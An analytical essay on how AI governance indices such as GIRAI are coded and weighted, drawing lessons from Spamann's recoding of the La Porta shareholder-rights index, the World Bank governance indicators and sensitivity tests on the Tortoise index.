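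China's published average for AI policy is 50.9 out of 100, almost the same as the American 51.1. That average depends on much more than the Interim Measures. For instance, China is one of only seven countries in the Global South with both a framework on AI's environmental impact and activities to implement it. GIRAI's public repository contains the survey data, a guide to the variables and the script that calculates the scores, so readers can see which choices the researchers made, change a single code and check how the result changes.

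Coding errors cannot be expected to cancel out over 17 indicators, because governments often deal with many topics in one document. A doubtful decision about that document's scope or reach is repeated on every indicator for which it counts. In Peru, an extreme case, a single decree published on 9 September 2025 covers 13 of the indicators. If it had been published a month later, it would have fallen outside the data collection period, and Peru would have appeared to have far weaker rules.

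### Who checks the coding

GIRAI relied on more than 160 researchers, reviewers, coordinators and partner institutions. Each country's researcher has to justify every code in writing, and the work then passes through three layers of review:

1. A country coordinator or regional supervisor checks that the answers are complete, looks for missing evidence and asks for corrections.
2. A global reviewer assesses the codes and the evidence independently, and can send a questionnaire back several times.
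3. A central data quality team compares countries and topics, and reopens answers that look inconsistent.

Researchers and reviewers can ask questions about methodology in a shared forum and get authoritative answers. The team archives the evidence and logs every comment, revision and approval.

This process is probably a good way to catch missing laws and plain mistakes. Researchers also work from sources in the original language, which matters for texts like the Chinese draft of April 2023, whose scope looks different in English. But they write their answers in English, so a reviewer who can't read the original has to trust the researcher's account of it.

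Review does not test reliability in the narrow sense of whether coders working separately would agree. A reviewer who sees the first coder's answer and justification may accept an answer they would not have chosen alone. Once the two have settled on a code, the final dataset does not show whether they disagreed. The GIRAI methodology gives no figure for agreement between coders who worked separately. It reports a statistical audit that calls the index "reliable", but the audit took the researchers' codes as given and varied the weights, the rescaling and the treatment of missing data.

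A useful figure would correct for luck. According to Adams and colleagues, 164 of 215 recent AI-related frameworks are non-binding, or about 76%. Two coders who entered "non-binding" at random that often, without opening a single document, would agree about 64% of the time (0.76² + 0.24²). The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

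If the coders agreed on 90% of frameworks, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64), or about 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A single kappa for the whole questionnaire would not help much, because some disagreements affect the scores far more than others. Coders could disagree fairly often about whether texts are binding with little effect on the scores. The fields to test first are reach, the line between guidelines and policies, and whether to record a second framework.

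GIRAI could publish something close to this without new research. Its log contains the original answers and the later corrections, so the team could report how often reviewers changed each field. A high rate for reach, for example, would show that the instructions on reach need revision. A low rate would be weaker evidence that the instructions are clear, since reviewers may have deferred to the researchers.

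*AGILE Index 2025* (2025) compiled its own evidence on 40 countries, up from 14 in the first edition, from policy documents, governance practices, research output and exposure to risks. A central team like this can more easily apply the same standard to every country, while GIRAI's researchers are more likely to know about an obscure ministerial guideline. Both approaches still need a published figure for agreement between coders.

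Language models could make such tests much cheaper. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler et al., 2026) develops detailed scoring guides for AI policy proposals, using expert feedback and computational checks. It then uses models trained on these guides as a benchmark for comparing general-purpose language models. A similar set-up could code every framework in GIRAI several times and flag the texts on which the results differ, since those most need a lawyer's attention.

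But different models may share a mistake, for example if most of the English commentary they learned from calls the Interim Measures an administrative regulation. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between models and lawyers who worked separately. Carvão and colleagues designed their method to expose trade-offs between policy goals rather than settle them, which seems right, since even complete agreement cannot establish that a guideline *should* get 7 points.

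### One European text in twenty national scores

GIRAI counts international rules as part of a country's framework only if they are binding there, to avoid giving credit for commitments that don't protect anyone. On this basis it counts three EU laws for every member state: the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the General Data Protection Regulation. One experienced EU researcher led the assessment of these laws, and the researchers for the other member states discussed it. The laws count towards 10 of the 17 AI policy indicators. These include all four indicators under "trust and safety" but not the three under "AI use in public service".

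The decision is sensible, because the AI Act does bind companies in Croatia and a table that showed Croatia as having no AI rules would be badly wrong. But it also puts one set of codes into many national scores. The 10 indicators carry 33% of the total, calculated from the published weights. Frameworks supply up to 16 of the 22 points on each indicator, so EU laws can provide up to 24 of the 100 points available to a member state. If the coders applied the 0.9 multiplier, which the AI Act's exclusion of military and national security uses seems to require, the maximum is about 21.6.

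The effect is easy to see in the country scores. On trust and safety, all 20 member states in the score table score between 68 and 84, above both the United Kingdom and the United States. (The text of the report gives the number of member states as 21.) On AI use in public service, where governments have to rely on their own measures, they range from 22 to 78. Croatia scores 69 on the first and 22 on the second. EU law is surely the main reason members look so similar on trust and safety, though national initiatives and general conditions also affect both scores.

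Errors spread in the same way. If the coders scored the AI Act too generously on impact assessments, all 20 countries would score too high on that indicator. The ranking among them would barely change, but countries outside the EU would look worse than they should. The 20 scores would not count as 20 separate pieces of evidence, because they all rest on the same law. Similarly, if the EU weakened a provision of the Act, 20 countries could lose points without any of their parliaments passing a law.

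By contrast, the binding AI laws of Illinois or Colorado add nothing to the United States' score, because GIRAI counts only national and federal frameworks and international ones that bind a country. A company in Chicago and a company in Zagreb may both face binding AI rules that their national legislatures did not write, but GIRAI counts only the rules in Zagreb. This is reasonable for an index of what national governments are responsible for, but misleading for anyone comparing the rules that companies face.

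Adams and colleagues recorded 76 cases in which a country gained enforceable rules on a topic between the two editions, and the AI Act accounts for 51 of them. They warn that the Act may hide how little progress other countries have made. Of the other 25 gains, nine were in the Global South.

Whether to count the EU AI Act once or 20 times depends on the claim. A count of countries where companies face binding AI rules should include every member state, but a count of legislatures that have chosen to write such rules should include the EU once, along with any member states that passed their own.

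## What comparative lawyers found when they checked earlier legal indices

The GIRAI methodology gives no figure for agreement between independent coders, but an older index shows how badly coding can go wrong. In the 1990s, four economists scored the company law of 49 countries. When a legal scholar later recoded the same rules with the help of local lawyers, most of the scores changed and several famous findings no longer held.

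### How company law became a score

In *Law and Finance* (1998), La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues asked why companies are owned and financed so differently around the world. They suspected the law was responsible. If small shareholders have few rights against the people who run a company, they will hesitate to buy its shares, and a few large owners will hold most of them.

To test this, they built the anti-director rights index, which gives a country one point for each of six rules:

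- Shareholders can vote by mailing in a proxy form.
- Companies can't make shareholders deposit their shares before a meeting, which would stop them from selling for some days.
- Minority shareholders can get their own candidates onto the board, through cumulative voting (casting all one's votes for one candidate) or proportional representation.
- Minority shareholders can challenge major decisions in court, or make the company buy their shares.
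- Existing shareholders get the first chance to buy new shares.
- Shareholders with 10% of the capital, or less, can call an extraordinary meeting.

They then grouped the countries by legal origin, the legal family from which a country's law is said to descend. Judges developed English common law by deciding disputes, and the British Empire spread it. Civil law relies on statutes and codes and has its roots in Roman law. The sample had 18 common-law countries and 31 civil-law countries, with the latter divided into French (21), German (6) and Scandinavian (4) branches.

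Common-law countries scored 4.00 on average and French-law countries 2.33. Countries with higher scores also had less concentrated share ownership. La Porta and colleagues argued that the law probably caused the difference in ownership, because most countries had received their legal family through conquest or colonisation, and the others had chosen it for its language or politics rather than to suit their stock markets.

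The argument was attractive, and the index was easy to apply. Economists used the index in well over 100 published papers, on subjects from dividends to financial crises.

### What the recoding changed

Spamann (2010), in *The "Antidirector Rights Index" Revisited*, corrected the scores of 33 of the 46 countries he checked. The correlation between the corrected and original scores was only 0.53. The working paper behind the article, Spamann (2008), in *'Law and Finance' Revisited*, describes how he did it:

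1. Leading lawyers in each country answered a questionnaire, often followed by many rounds of further questions. Spamann left out Indonesia, Sri Lanka and Zimbabwe because he could not find a suitable lawyer there who would reply.
2. He checked all the answers against the statutes, precedents and legal commentaries themselves, in translation where necessary.
3. He coded them under a 15-page protocol that covered every plausible reading of the original definitions, and documented the law in a 197-page appendix.

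The original team had collected its data without lawyers, mostly from secondary sources such as the accounting firm Price Waterhouse's business guides. It cited only "company law or commercial code" as its source for the index.

Many of the mistakes were inconsistencies. Finland and the United States both allowed cumulative voting only if a company's charter provided for it, but the United States got the point and Finland didn't. Austria and Germany had almost identical provisions on new shares, yet only Austria got the point. Either score would have been defensible if both countries in a pair had received it.

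Other scores were wrong on any reasonable reading. Of the 46 countries, all except Mexico and Pakistan gave minority shareholders a way to challenge major decisions or leave the company, but only 24 had received the point for this.

The table shows some of the results. Its last column is from a revised index that three of the four original economists published with Simeon Djankov.

| Country or family | Original | Corrected (law of 1997) | Revised |
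|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| France | 3 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Germany | 1 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Thailand | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Common-law average | 4.00 | 3.94 | 4.22 |
| French-law average | 2.33 | 3.40 | 2.90 |
| German-law average | 2.33 | 4.17 | 3.50 |
| Scandinavian average | 3.00 | 4.00 | 3.63 |

These errors created most of the difference between common-law and civil-law countries, whereas random errors would have blurred it. In Spamann's country scores, 24 of the 25 corrections to civil-law countries were upward, while five of the eight corrections to common-law countries were downward. The corrections reduced the gap from about 1.6 points to 0.3, and the remaining gap is not statistically significant.

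Spamann had to choose between readings too, but his choices don't seem to have favoured his conclusion. The readings he thought most sensible also agreed best with the original scores. If he had defined the rules so that the United States kept its score of 5, the correlation would have dropped to 0.28 and the two groups would have had almost the same average.

The original and corrected codes disagreed much more on some rules than on others. Their correlation was 0.98 for the share of capital needed to call a meeting, which is a number in a statute, but 0.22 for the protection of oppressed minorities. An average for the whole index would hide this difference.

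Spamann also gives an example of why asking people to review existing scores is a weak check. Two economists, Marco Pagano and Paolo Volpin, had sent legal experts and practitioners the original definitions and their country's original scores, and asked what had changed since 1993. The respondents pointed out only eight errors. Spamann suspects that they each read the definitions in whatever way made the existing score correct. This wasn't a fair test of the experts, because Pagano and Volpin were updating the index rather than auditing it. But GIRAI's reviewers also start from an existing code, and they may likewise interpret the definitions to fit it.

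### Which findings survived

Spamann reran the best-known studies with the corrected and revised scores. This table counts the regressions in which the link was statistically significant at the 10% level:

| Claim about stronger shareholder protection | Original | Corrected | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership is less concentrated | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Stock markets are larger | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
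| Currencies fell less in the Asian financial crisis | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Investment flows to growing industries (tested together with creditor rights) | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The claim about the Asian crisis held up least well. It was based on 20 emerging markets, and with the corrected scores the estimated effect was zero to three decimal places.

Spamann is a little too harsh on the claim about ownership. With the 39 countries of the original study, the corrected index gives almost the same result as the original one, and it is still significant. The link disappears when he adds Uruguay and Venezuela and uses an improved measure of creditor rights. This makes the finding too fragile to rely on, but it did not come entirely from coding errors. However, when he compares the share of widely held companies in high-scoring and low-scoring countries in a second test, he finds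 no significant difference using the corrected index.

Better coding also did not make the index a good measure of shareholder protection. The corrected score of 2 puts the United States level with Venezuela and Ecuador. That is an accurate count of six rules in Delaware company law and federal securities law, but it is hard to believe that small investors are equally safe in the three countries. The corrected scores could therefore fail to predict stock market size either because law matters little or because these six rules are the wrong ones to count. Spamann's work can't show which explanation is right, because he deliberately kept the original rules.

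### The revised index and the reply

Djankov, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (2008) acknowledged that scholars had criticised the old index as ad hoc, ambiguous and wrongly coded in places. Their revised version covers 72 countries and the law of May 2003. It no longer gives points for rules that are optional for companies, so the United States lost its point for cumulative voting. The revised index has a correlation of 0.60 with the original, and common-law countries again score well above French-law ones, at 4.19 against 2.91.

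According to Spamann, this gap has little to do with the passage of time or with coding mistakes, since the revised index adopted most of his corrections. He traces it to two rules whose definitions changed:

- **Depositing shares.** A country loses the point if its law explicitly lets companies require a deposit, but apparently keeps it if companies can do so under a general freedom to write their own charters. Germany gets 0 and the United States 1, though companies in both could impose the requirement.
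- **Oppressed minorities.** A country gets the full point if shareholders can challenge decisions that are "unfair, prejudicial, oppressive, or abusive". These terms come from English company law, where courts have read them both broadly and very narrowly. Without a coding protocol, another coder can't know which reading to use.

In the published averages, these two rules account for 1.12 points of the 1.28-point gap between common-law and French-law countries. Common-law countries lead by 0.50 points on the first rule (100% against 50%) and by 0.62 on the second (90% against 28%). The other four rules nearly cancel out, because French-law countries do better on board representation and on the right to buy new shares. The index therefore gives little support to the claim that common law protects shareholders better unless one accepts its definitions of these two rules.

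In *The Economic Consequences of Legal Origins* (2008), La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer replied to early versions of Spamann's work. They wrote that they had corrected their mistakes and adopted less ambiguous measures, and that "these improvements have strengthened the original results".

This is fair for stock markets but not for ownership. Their main new measure, the anti-self-dealing index, is based on lawyers' accounts of how their country's law would treat one hypothetical transaction in which a controlling shareholder has a conflict of interest. In Djankov's article, the index's link with ownership concentration is not significant when the regression controls for how quickly courts work. The regression in the reply omits that control, and the link becomes significant at the 10% level. La Porta and colleagues concede in a footnote that the theory on this point is ambiguous and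 the ownership data are poor.

La Porta and colleagues' better argument is that they found differences between legal families in many areas unrelated to the six rules. They estimate that, at the same income per person, French-law countries require about twice as many steps to start a business as common-law countries. French-law countries also have more state ownership of banks and newspapers, more labour regulation, more conscription and more formal court procedures. La Porta and colleagues complain that critics rarely address this whole pattern.

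They have a point, because it would be odd if unrelated coding errors in a dozen datasets all favoured the same family. But the errors may be related, since several of the same economists built many of these datasets, and the first index shows that mistakes can line up with a hypothesis. When Djankov and others revised another of these economists' early measures, on the rights of creditors, they corrected the scores of 13 of 47 countries, and the old and new scores had a correlation of 0.73. The breadth of the results is good evidence that the families differ in something, but it doesn't show that any particular score is accurate.

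Researchers continued to test causal theories with legal data from many countries despite the dispute. In a review of this work, Spamann (2015) found that it had grown tremendously over two decades. He had earlier called the scoring of legal rules a pathbreaking innovation that would outlast the errors in the first index.

### Are the legal families real?

Comparative lawyers had grown sceptical of legal families well before economists used them as a variable in regressions. In *Comparative Law by Numbers*, Michaels (2009) introduced the economists' work to his colleagues. He asked what they could criticise in it, what they could learn from it, and whether economics and statistics would replace comparative law.

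Part of the trouble is that legal families were meant to group countries by general features of their legal systems, not by the content of particular rules. The standard textbook by Konrad Zweigert and Hein Kötz, which La Porta and colleagues quote, uses five features: history, style of legal reasoning, distinctive institutions, sources of law and ideology. Two countries in the same family can therefore have quite different company law. In Spamann's corrected scores, for example, France has 5 points and Belgium has 2.

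Assigning countries to legal families also takes judgement. *Law and Finance* classifies a country by the first laws it adopted, regardless of later changes. Thailand counts as a common-law country despite "enormous French influence" since then. Japan counts as German although American occupiers rewrote much of its company law. Italy counts as French with some German influence. Canada's scores are based on Ontario's law and leave out Quebec, which has civil law.

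La Porta and colleagues had often put former communist countries in a separate socialist family. By 2008 academics and officials from these countries had objected, so La Porta and colleagues moved them to the French or German family according to the main influence on their new commercial laws. They report that leaving these countries out doesn't change their substantive results. But a country's legal family was supposed to be a historical fact that economic conditions could not affect, and for these countries it now depended on laws they had adopted since 1989.

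The rules within a legal family can also change quickly. In an earlier paper on the same index, Spamann (2006) coded the law of both 1997 and 2005. In the scores he later published, South Korea rose from 4 to 6 over those eight years and Italy from 2 to 4. Reforms like these weaken the assumption that a country's score simply reflects its legal inheritance.

Another approach is to derive the groups from data, as the comparative lawyer Mathias Siems did in a 2016 study of legal taxonomies. He compared countries on a range of coded features and used network analysis to sort similar ones into four groups: a "global Anglosphere", a "modern European legal culture", "rule by law" and "weak law in transition". English-speaking countries still stand apart to some degree, but there is no French family, and two of the groups concern how law works in a country more than where it came from. This method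 is easier to repeat than a historian's judgement, but it isn't neutral, because the researcher's choice of features determines much of the result.

La Porta and colleagues admit that no country is a pure type and that the legal families have influenced one another a great deal. They still describe common law as a strategy of supporting private markets and civil law as one of replacing market outcomes with those the state wants. This is close to Bradford's contrast between market-driven and state-driven regulation, and both are more convincing as descriptions of tendencies than as guides to any particular rule.

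### How the Worldwide Governance Indicators combine opinions

Some indices compare legal systems by asking people how well the law works instead of coding legal texts. The best known are the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, which Daniel Kaufmann and Aart Kraay began in the 1990s. One of the six indicators is the rule of law, which covers how far people trust and follow the rules of society, with particular attention to contracts, property rights, the police, the courts and crime.

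The indicators rest on ratings from many organisations, including surveys of households and companies, commercial risk analysts, charities and public bodies. Kaufmann, Kraay and Massimo Mastruzzi described the method in 2010. They treat each rating as a noisy signal of an underlying quality that nobody can observe directly, put the ratings on a common scale on which the world average is 0, and take a weighted average:

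weight of a source = (1 / its error variance) / (1 + the sum of 1 / error variance over all the country's sources)

standard error = 1 / √(1 + the same sum)

The error variance estimates how noisy a source is, based on how closely the source agrees with the others. The 1 in the formula pulls countries with little data towards the world average.

Suppose a country has three sources, each with an error variance of 0.5, and their ratings average 1.0. Each source adds 2 to the sum, for a total of 6, so each source's weight is 2/(1 + 6), or 2/7. The estimate is 0.86 with a standard error of 0.38, and the 90% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.5. With twelve such sources, the estimate would be 0.96 and the interval about 0.6 to 1.3. Few indices of AI governance report their uncertainty this openly.

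But the calculation assumes that the sources' errors are independent. If twelve analysts all read the same newspapers, they may all make the same mistake, and the interval will then be too narrow. The weights can make this worse, because a better-informed source that disagrees with the common opinion looks less precise than one that repeats it.

### Critics and defenders

Marcus Kurtz and Andrew Schrank argued in 2007 that such ratings are biased. Raters may think well of a government because the economy has been growing, and many are business people, who may confuse good administration with policies they like. Kurtz and Schrank looked mainly at the government effectiveness indicator, but their concern applies equally to opinions about courts. Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi replied in the same journal that the evidence did not support these charges.

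Melissa Thomas raised a more basic objection in 2010. A measure should not be used without evidence that it captures the concept in its name, and Thomas found that the World Bank's team had supplied none. Kaufmann and his co-authors replied that this test had little relevance to their indicators, and that Thomas had not shown that the indicators measured governance badly. Their reply is only partly satisfying. A measure may be valid even if nobody has shown that it is, but the burden of proof should surely lie with those who publish it.

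Laura Langbein and Stephen Knack asked whether the six indicators measure six different things. Their statistical analysis suggested that all six reflect one broad idea of good government. This matters for anyone who uses the rule-of-law score alone, because a high score might reflect a country's general reputation as much as its courts. Indicators can correlate highly and still measure different things, since countries with honest officials may well have good courts. But the high correlation makes it hard to show that the rule-of-law score measures anything the other five don't.

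Mila Versteeg and Tom Ginsburg found something similar in 2017 when they compared the rule-of-law measures of the World Bank, the World Justice Project, the Heritage Foundation and Freedom House. The four organisations define the rule of law in clearly different ways, but their scores largely agree. Some definitions include human rights or low crime, while others stay closer to courts and property.

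Researchers working from the same six rules for the shareholder index got scores with a correlation of 0.53, whereas these organisations started from different definitions and got nearly the same ranking. Experts who share an impression of a country will give it similar scores whether or not the impression is right, so their closer agreement doesn't show that opinion is a better guide to law than reading it. When a coder reads a statute and scores it, somebody else can check the reading and correct any errors.

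### The rule-of-law data inside GIRAI

GIRAI uses these measures directly. Adams and colleagues take its Rule of Law indicator from the Worldwide Governance Indicators, which cover all 135 countries and jurisdictions. Two other indicators come from the World Justice Project, a non-profit that surveys the public and legal experts. One measures whether fundamental labour rights are effectively guaranteed. The other measures access to public information by averaging a score for the right to information with one for the publication of laws and government data.

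The published structure of the index gives their weights. Each of the five dimensions is worth 20% of the total, and enabling conditions make up 30% of each dimension, so they carry 6% per dimension, divided equally among the indicators there:

| Indicator | Source | Share of GIRAI's total |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of law | Worldwide Governance Indicators | 3% |
| Labour rights | World Justice Project | 3% |
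| Access to public information | World Justice Project | 2% |

The country with the best rule-of-law rating gets 100 on that indicator and the country with the worst gets 0, which makes a 3-point difference in the total score. Making all of a country's AI frameworks binding instead of non-binding would add at most about 2.7 points. A country's reputation for the rule of law can therefore affect its score as much as the legal force of all its AI rules.

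The rule-of-law rating is oddly paired with the share of electricity from low-carbon sources, the only other enabling condition in the ethics and sustainability dimension. The correlation between the two is 0.14, so a country can make up for a low rule-of-law rating with a high share of low-carbon electricity.

The three indicators are also not fully independent, since the World Bank's team has used the World Justice Project's data as one of its sources. A mistaken impression of a country's courts could affect both.

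The World Justice Project covers only 116 of the 135 countries. For the other 19, Adams and colleagues use older data from the same source where they can find it, and otherwise the average for countries in the same region and income group. This is a sensible way to fill a gap in a large index, but a reader who looks up labour rights in one of these countries may find a score based on other countries' data. Anyone quoting such a score should first check GIRAI's public data to see whether it is an observation or an estimate.

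The rule-of-law indicator is still useful for rough comparisons. Adams and colleagues include it as a condition that helps or hinders AI governance, and any of the four rule-of-law measures would distinguish Norway from Afghanistan. But it can't show whether a particular country's courts can handle a dispute about an algorithm.

### What carries over to AI indices

Some problems with the shareholder index, including its treatment of optional rules, apply almost unchanged to AI indices. Many rules in company law apply only if a company adopts them, and many provisions in AI law have no effect until a ministry acts on them. A coder has to know whether a statute that *allows* a regulator to require safety tests counts as requiring them. Either answer is defensible, provided coders use the same one for both Austria and Germany.

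The direction of errors matters as much as their number. An AI index could easily score countries too low if their laws are hard to find in English, just as the shareholder index did with civil-law countries. GIRAI is much better protected against this because its researchers read the original texts. Its data and formulas are also public, so a critic could start recoding it now. Recoders should work from the laws themselves, without seeing the original codes, because Pagano and Volpin's respondents noticed so few errors.

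The anti-self-dealing index's use of a standard case is also worth borrowing, whatever one thinks of its results. The World Bank's *Doing Business* report used standard cases too. An AI index could ask lawyers in every country about the same case, rather than whether their country has rules on transparency. For example, if a bank's software rejects a loan application and the applicant wants to know why, what must the bank tell the applicant, and what happens if it refuses? The answers would draw on data protection, consumer and banking law as well as AI statutes. They would cover only the chosen case, so an index would need several cases.

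Other findings don't apply well to AI rules, mainly because the rules are so new. Spamann's lawyers could consult decades of court decisions and commentaries on company law. For many AI rules there are hardly any, so a local lawyer may have to guess how a court would read an unclear clause, and two good lawyers may guess differently. Some disagreement between coders would then reflect real uncertainty in the law, and the accurate code would be "unsettled". But a government's AI rules are few enough for one person to read, which was never true of company law.

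Scores for AI rules will also go out of date faster than scores for shareholder rules. Spamann's corrected scores for 1997 and 2005 have a correlation of 0.86, so an eight-year-old score was still a reasonable guide to most countries' rules. China has added several binding instruments on AI since September 2025 alone.

Legal origin is of little use for comparing AI rules. Ireland has common law and France has civil law, but the EU's AI Act applies to companies in both. More importantly, the argument that law *causes* economic outcomes depended on countries having received their legal families long before they had modern stock markets. But governments write AI statutes while watching their own AI companies and one another, so a country may have light rules because it wants to please a large AI industry, or heavy rules because it has no such industry to protect. An index showing that countries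 with certain AI rules attract more investment is therefore not evidence that the rules attracted it.

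## How far a rank depends on the builder's choices

Even if all coders interpreted the legal texts the same way, a country's rank would still depend on how the index combines dozens of indicators into one number. GIRAI's builders had to choose a common scale for the indicators, weight each one, and decide whether a good result on one can offset a bad result on another. Other defensible choices would have given many countries a different rank.

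### Scales, weights and averages

GIRAI scores every indicator from 0 to 100, but 100 doesn't always mean the same thing. On an AI policy indicator it means full marks, 22 points, whether or not any country earns them. On the enabling conditions, such as the rule of law, it means only the best result among the countries covered:

score = 100 × (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

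The choice between these scales can affect ranks. A country with 11 of the 22 possible points on an AI policy indicator scores 50. If the countries covered ranged from 0 to 18 points, the formula above would give it 61. Using that formula for every AI policy indicator would spread countries' AI policy scores further apart, so AI policy would influence the ranking more even though its official weight stayed the same. The formula also makes each country's score depend on the others, so when the leader improves, almost every other country's score falls.

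The pillar weights (60% for AI policy, 10% for civil society and 30% for enabling conditions) originated in an exercise for the first edition, in which core team members divided 100 points among that edition's pillars. They gave 80 points to what governments do and 20 to other actors. Adams and colleagues kept the idea that governments matter most. They set the civil society weight at 10% partly because the data on civil society are uneven, and they hope to raise the weight as the data improve.

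The structure of the index also creates less obvious weights. The five dimensions count equally, however many indicators they contain. AI literacy, one of three AI policy indicators in its dimension, therefore carries 4% of the total, while safety and security, one of four in its dimension, carries 3%. Literacy gets a third more weight than safety, though probably nobody decided that it matters more.

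GIRAI combines the pillars with an arithmetic average, which lets a high score on one pillar fully compensate for a low score on another. The main alternative is a geometric average, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them. With P for AI policy, C for civil society and E for enabling conditions, the two are:

arithmetic average = 0.6 × P + 0.1 × C + 0.3 × E

geometric average = P^0.6 × C^0.1 × E^0.3

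A geometric average favours balanced countries. In its plain form, a zero on any pillar brings the whole score down to zero.

The last step cuts a country's score for documented government use of unacceptable-risk AI, such as social scoring or some kinds of biometric surveillance. One case lowers the score by 4%, two by 7%, three by 9%, and four or more by 10%. The cut affects 35 of the 135 countries.

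### An example with two countries

Suppose country A scores 50, 10 and 40 on three pillars, and country B scores 35, 50 and 55. A scores higher on the first pillar, AI policy, and B on the other two.

| Method | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIRAI's weights, arithmetic average | 43.0 | 42.5 | A |
| Equal weights, arithmetic average | 33.3 | 46.7 | B |
| GIRAI's weights, one documented case in A | 41.3 | 42.5 | B |
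| GIRAI's weights, plain geometric average | 39.8 | 41.5 | B |

A loses its lead if a single percentage point of weight moves from AI policy to civil society. With the resulting weights of 59%, 11% and 30%, B leads by 42.65 to 42.60. It would be hard to argue that 10% is right for civil society and 11% is wrong, so the example gives no good reason to say that A governs AI better than B. It is more informative to say that A has stronger policies, while B has a more active civil society and better general conditions.

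The penalty also reverses the order, but researchers can only record misuse that somebody has made public. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that evidence may be scarce where civil society is weak or the government restricts information. If A has a free press and B doesn't, A's score may be cut partly because journalists there could report the case.

### What the statistical audit did

Adams and colleagues report an audit that recalculated GIRAI's ranking with 47 different models. Of these, 42 come from combining:

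- seven ways of normalising the indicators
- three sets of weights (GIRAI's own, equal weights, and random weights within a set range)
- two kinds of average for the pillars, arithmetic and geometric

The remaining five methods rank countries by comparing their positions rather than their scores. The Borda method, for example, gives a country one point for every country below it on each indicator, then adds up the points. Such methods ignore the size of the gaps between countries' scores.

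The results depend heavily on the choice of models. Changing the normalisation while keeping an arithmetic average had little effect. Using equal weights had a larger effect because it raises civil society from 10% to a third of the score. Geometric averages changed the ranking most, especially with equal weights, because many countries score zero on GIRAI's survey indicators.

The audit's main figures cover only linear models, which rescale each indicator along a straight line. In these models, 32.6% of countries move 5 places or fewer and 65.2% move 10 or fewer. "Move" seems to mean the distance between a country's best and worst rank, because the widths of the published rank intervals give almost the same percentages.

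These are some of the intervals:

| Country | Published rank | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Latvia | 9 | 8 to 23 |
| Switzerland | 19 | 7 to 19 |
| United States | 27 | 21 to 33 |
| China | 42 | 40 to 72 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48 to 79 |

Ranks are most stable at the top and bottom of the list. About half of the countries ranked 46th to 90th have rank intervals wider than 10 places, compared with fewer than a third of those above them and fewer than a quarter of those below.

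The published rank is often toward one end of the interval. China's is close to the best rank it gets under any of these models, while South Africa's is close to its worst. The weight on AI policy probably explains this. China's average on that pillar is almost the same as the United States', so China does better when the pillar gets 60% of the weight than when it gets a third. South Africa presumably does better on the other pillars. The published ranks of 42nd and 77th follow correctly from GIRAI's formula, but they make the difference between the two countries look more certain than it is.

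### Why the published intervals are narrow

The intervals come from the 15 models, out of 47, that combine one of five linear normalisations with one of three sets of weights and an arithmetic average. Adams and colleagues dropped each country's highest and lowest rank, leaving 13 ranks per country. At least two of the 15 models must therefore have ranked China 72nd or lower, because a single such rank would have been dropped.

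They defend this selection mainly by arguing that the linear models respect the structure of the index and give intervals that are easier to interpret. This is a convincing reason for leaving out the methods based on positions, some of which ignore GIRAI's pillars and weights altogether. Someone who wants to know how reliable GIRAI's ranking is doesn't need to know how a completely different index would turn out.

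It is less convincing for geometric averages. Adams and colleagues argue that responsible AI is a new field in which many countries still have zeros, so a method that penalizes zeros would provide little information about countries at an early stage. But reasonable people differ on whether good courts and cheap phones can make up for having no AI policy. GIRAI itself applies a penalty so that strong results elsewhere don't fully offset a government's misuse of AI, which is an argument against letting high scores fully make up for low ones.

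The audit had also softened its geometric average by adding 50 to every pillar score before averaging and subtracting 50 from the result. In the example above, this reduces B's lead of 1.7 points to a virtual tie, with A at 42.06 and B at 42.05. Even this mild version changed GIRAI's ranks more than any other choice. A second set of published intervals that included this version would have shown readers which countries' ranks depend on compensation between pillars.

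The intervals leave out other uncertainty as well. None of the listed models changes the size of the penalty, and the intervals don't reflect doubts about how individual laws were coded. The intervals also rely on estimates for missing data. When the audit recalculated the ranking without these estimates, Palestine and Antigua and Barbuda each moved by 10 places or more.

Adams and colleagues call the audit independent but don't name the person or organisation that carried it out. The audit used an adapted version of the COIN tool, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed for checking composite indices, but this doesn't make it an audit by the Centre. Daniela Benavente, who co-wrote GIRAI's methodology, also co-wrote the tool's user guide. Her expertise is a good sign for the quality of the work, but readers can't confirm from the methodology that the auditor was independent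 of the builders. They can repeat much of the work, since GIRAI's data and scoring script are public.

### Random weights and the Tortoise index

GIRAI's audit tested three sets of weights. In *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*, Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024) tested many more on the 2023 Tortoise index, which ranked 62 countries by AI capacity. Tortoise gave research 26% of the score, commercial ventures 24%, talent 15%, development 14%, infrastructure 11%, the operating environment 6% and government strategy 4%. It acknowledged that these weights were subjective, and based them largely on how complete the data were.

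The re-analysis works as follows:

1. Draw a random weight for each of the seven dimensions.
2. Calculate every country's score with those weights and rank the countries.
3. Repeat this many times, recording how often each country takes each position and how often it beats each of the others.
4. Build a new ranking in which each country stands above those it beats in more than half of the draws. (A voting rule settles any case where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.)

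Campello and colleagues did this twice, once with unrestricted weights and once with weights that kept Tortoise's order of importance, in which research counts most and government strategy least.

| Country | Tortoise rank | Any weights | Weights in Tortoise's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| China | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Canada | 5 | 6 | 7 |
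| South Korea | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Israel | 7 | below 10 | 5 |
| Germany | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Switzerland | 9 | below 10 | 6 |
| Finland | 10 | 8 | below 10 |

The first three countries keep their places in both columns. The United Kingdom stays fourth only if one accepts Tortoise's order of importance, and the places below it are much less certain. Canada and South Korea swap places if one percentage point of weight moves from the operating environment to infrastructure.

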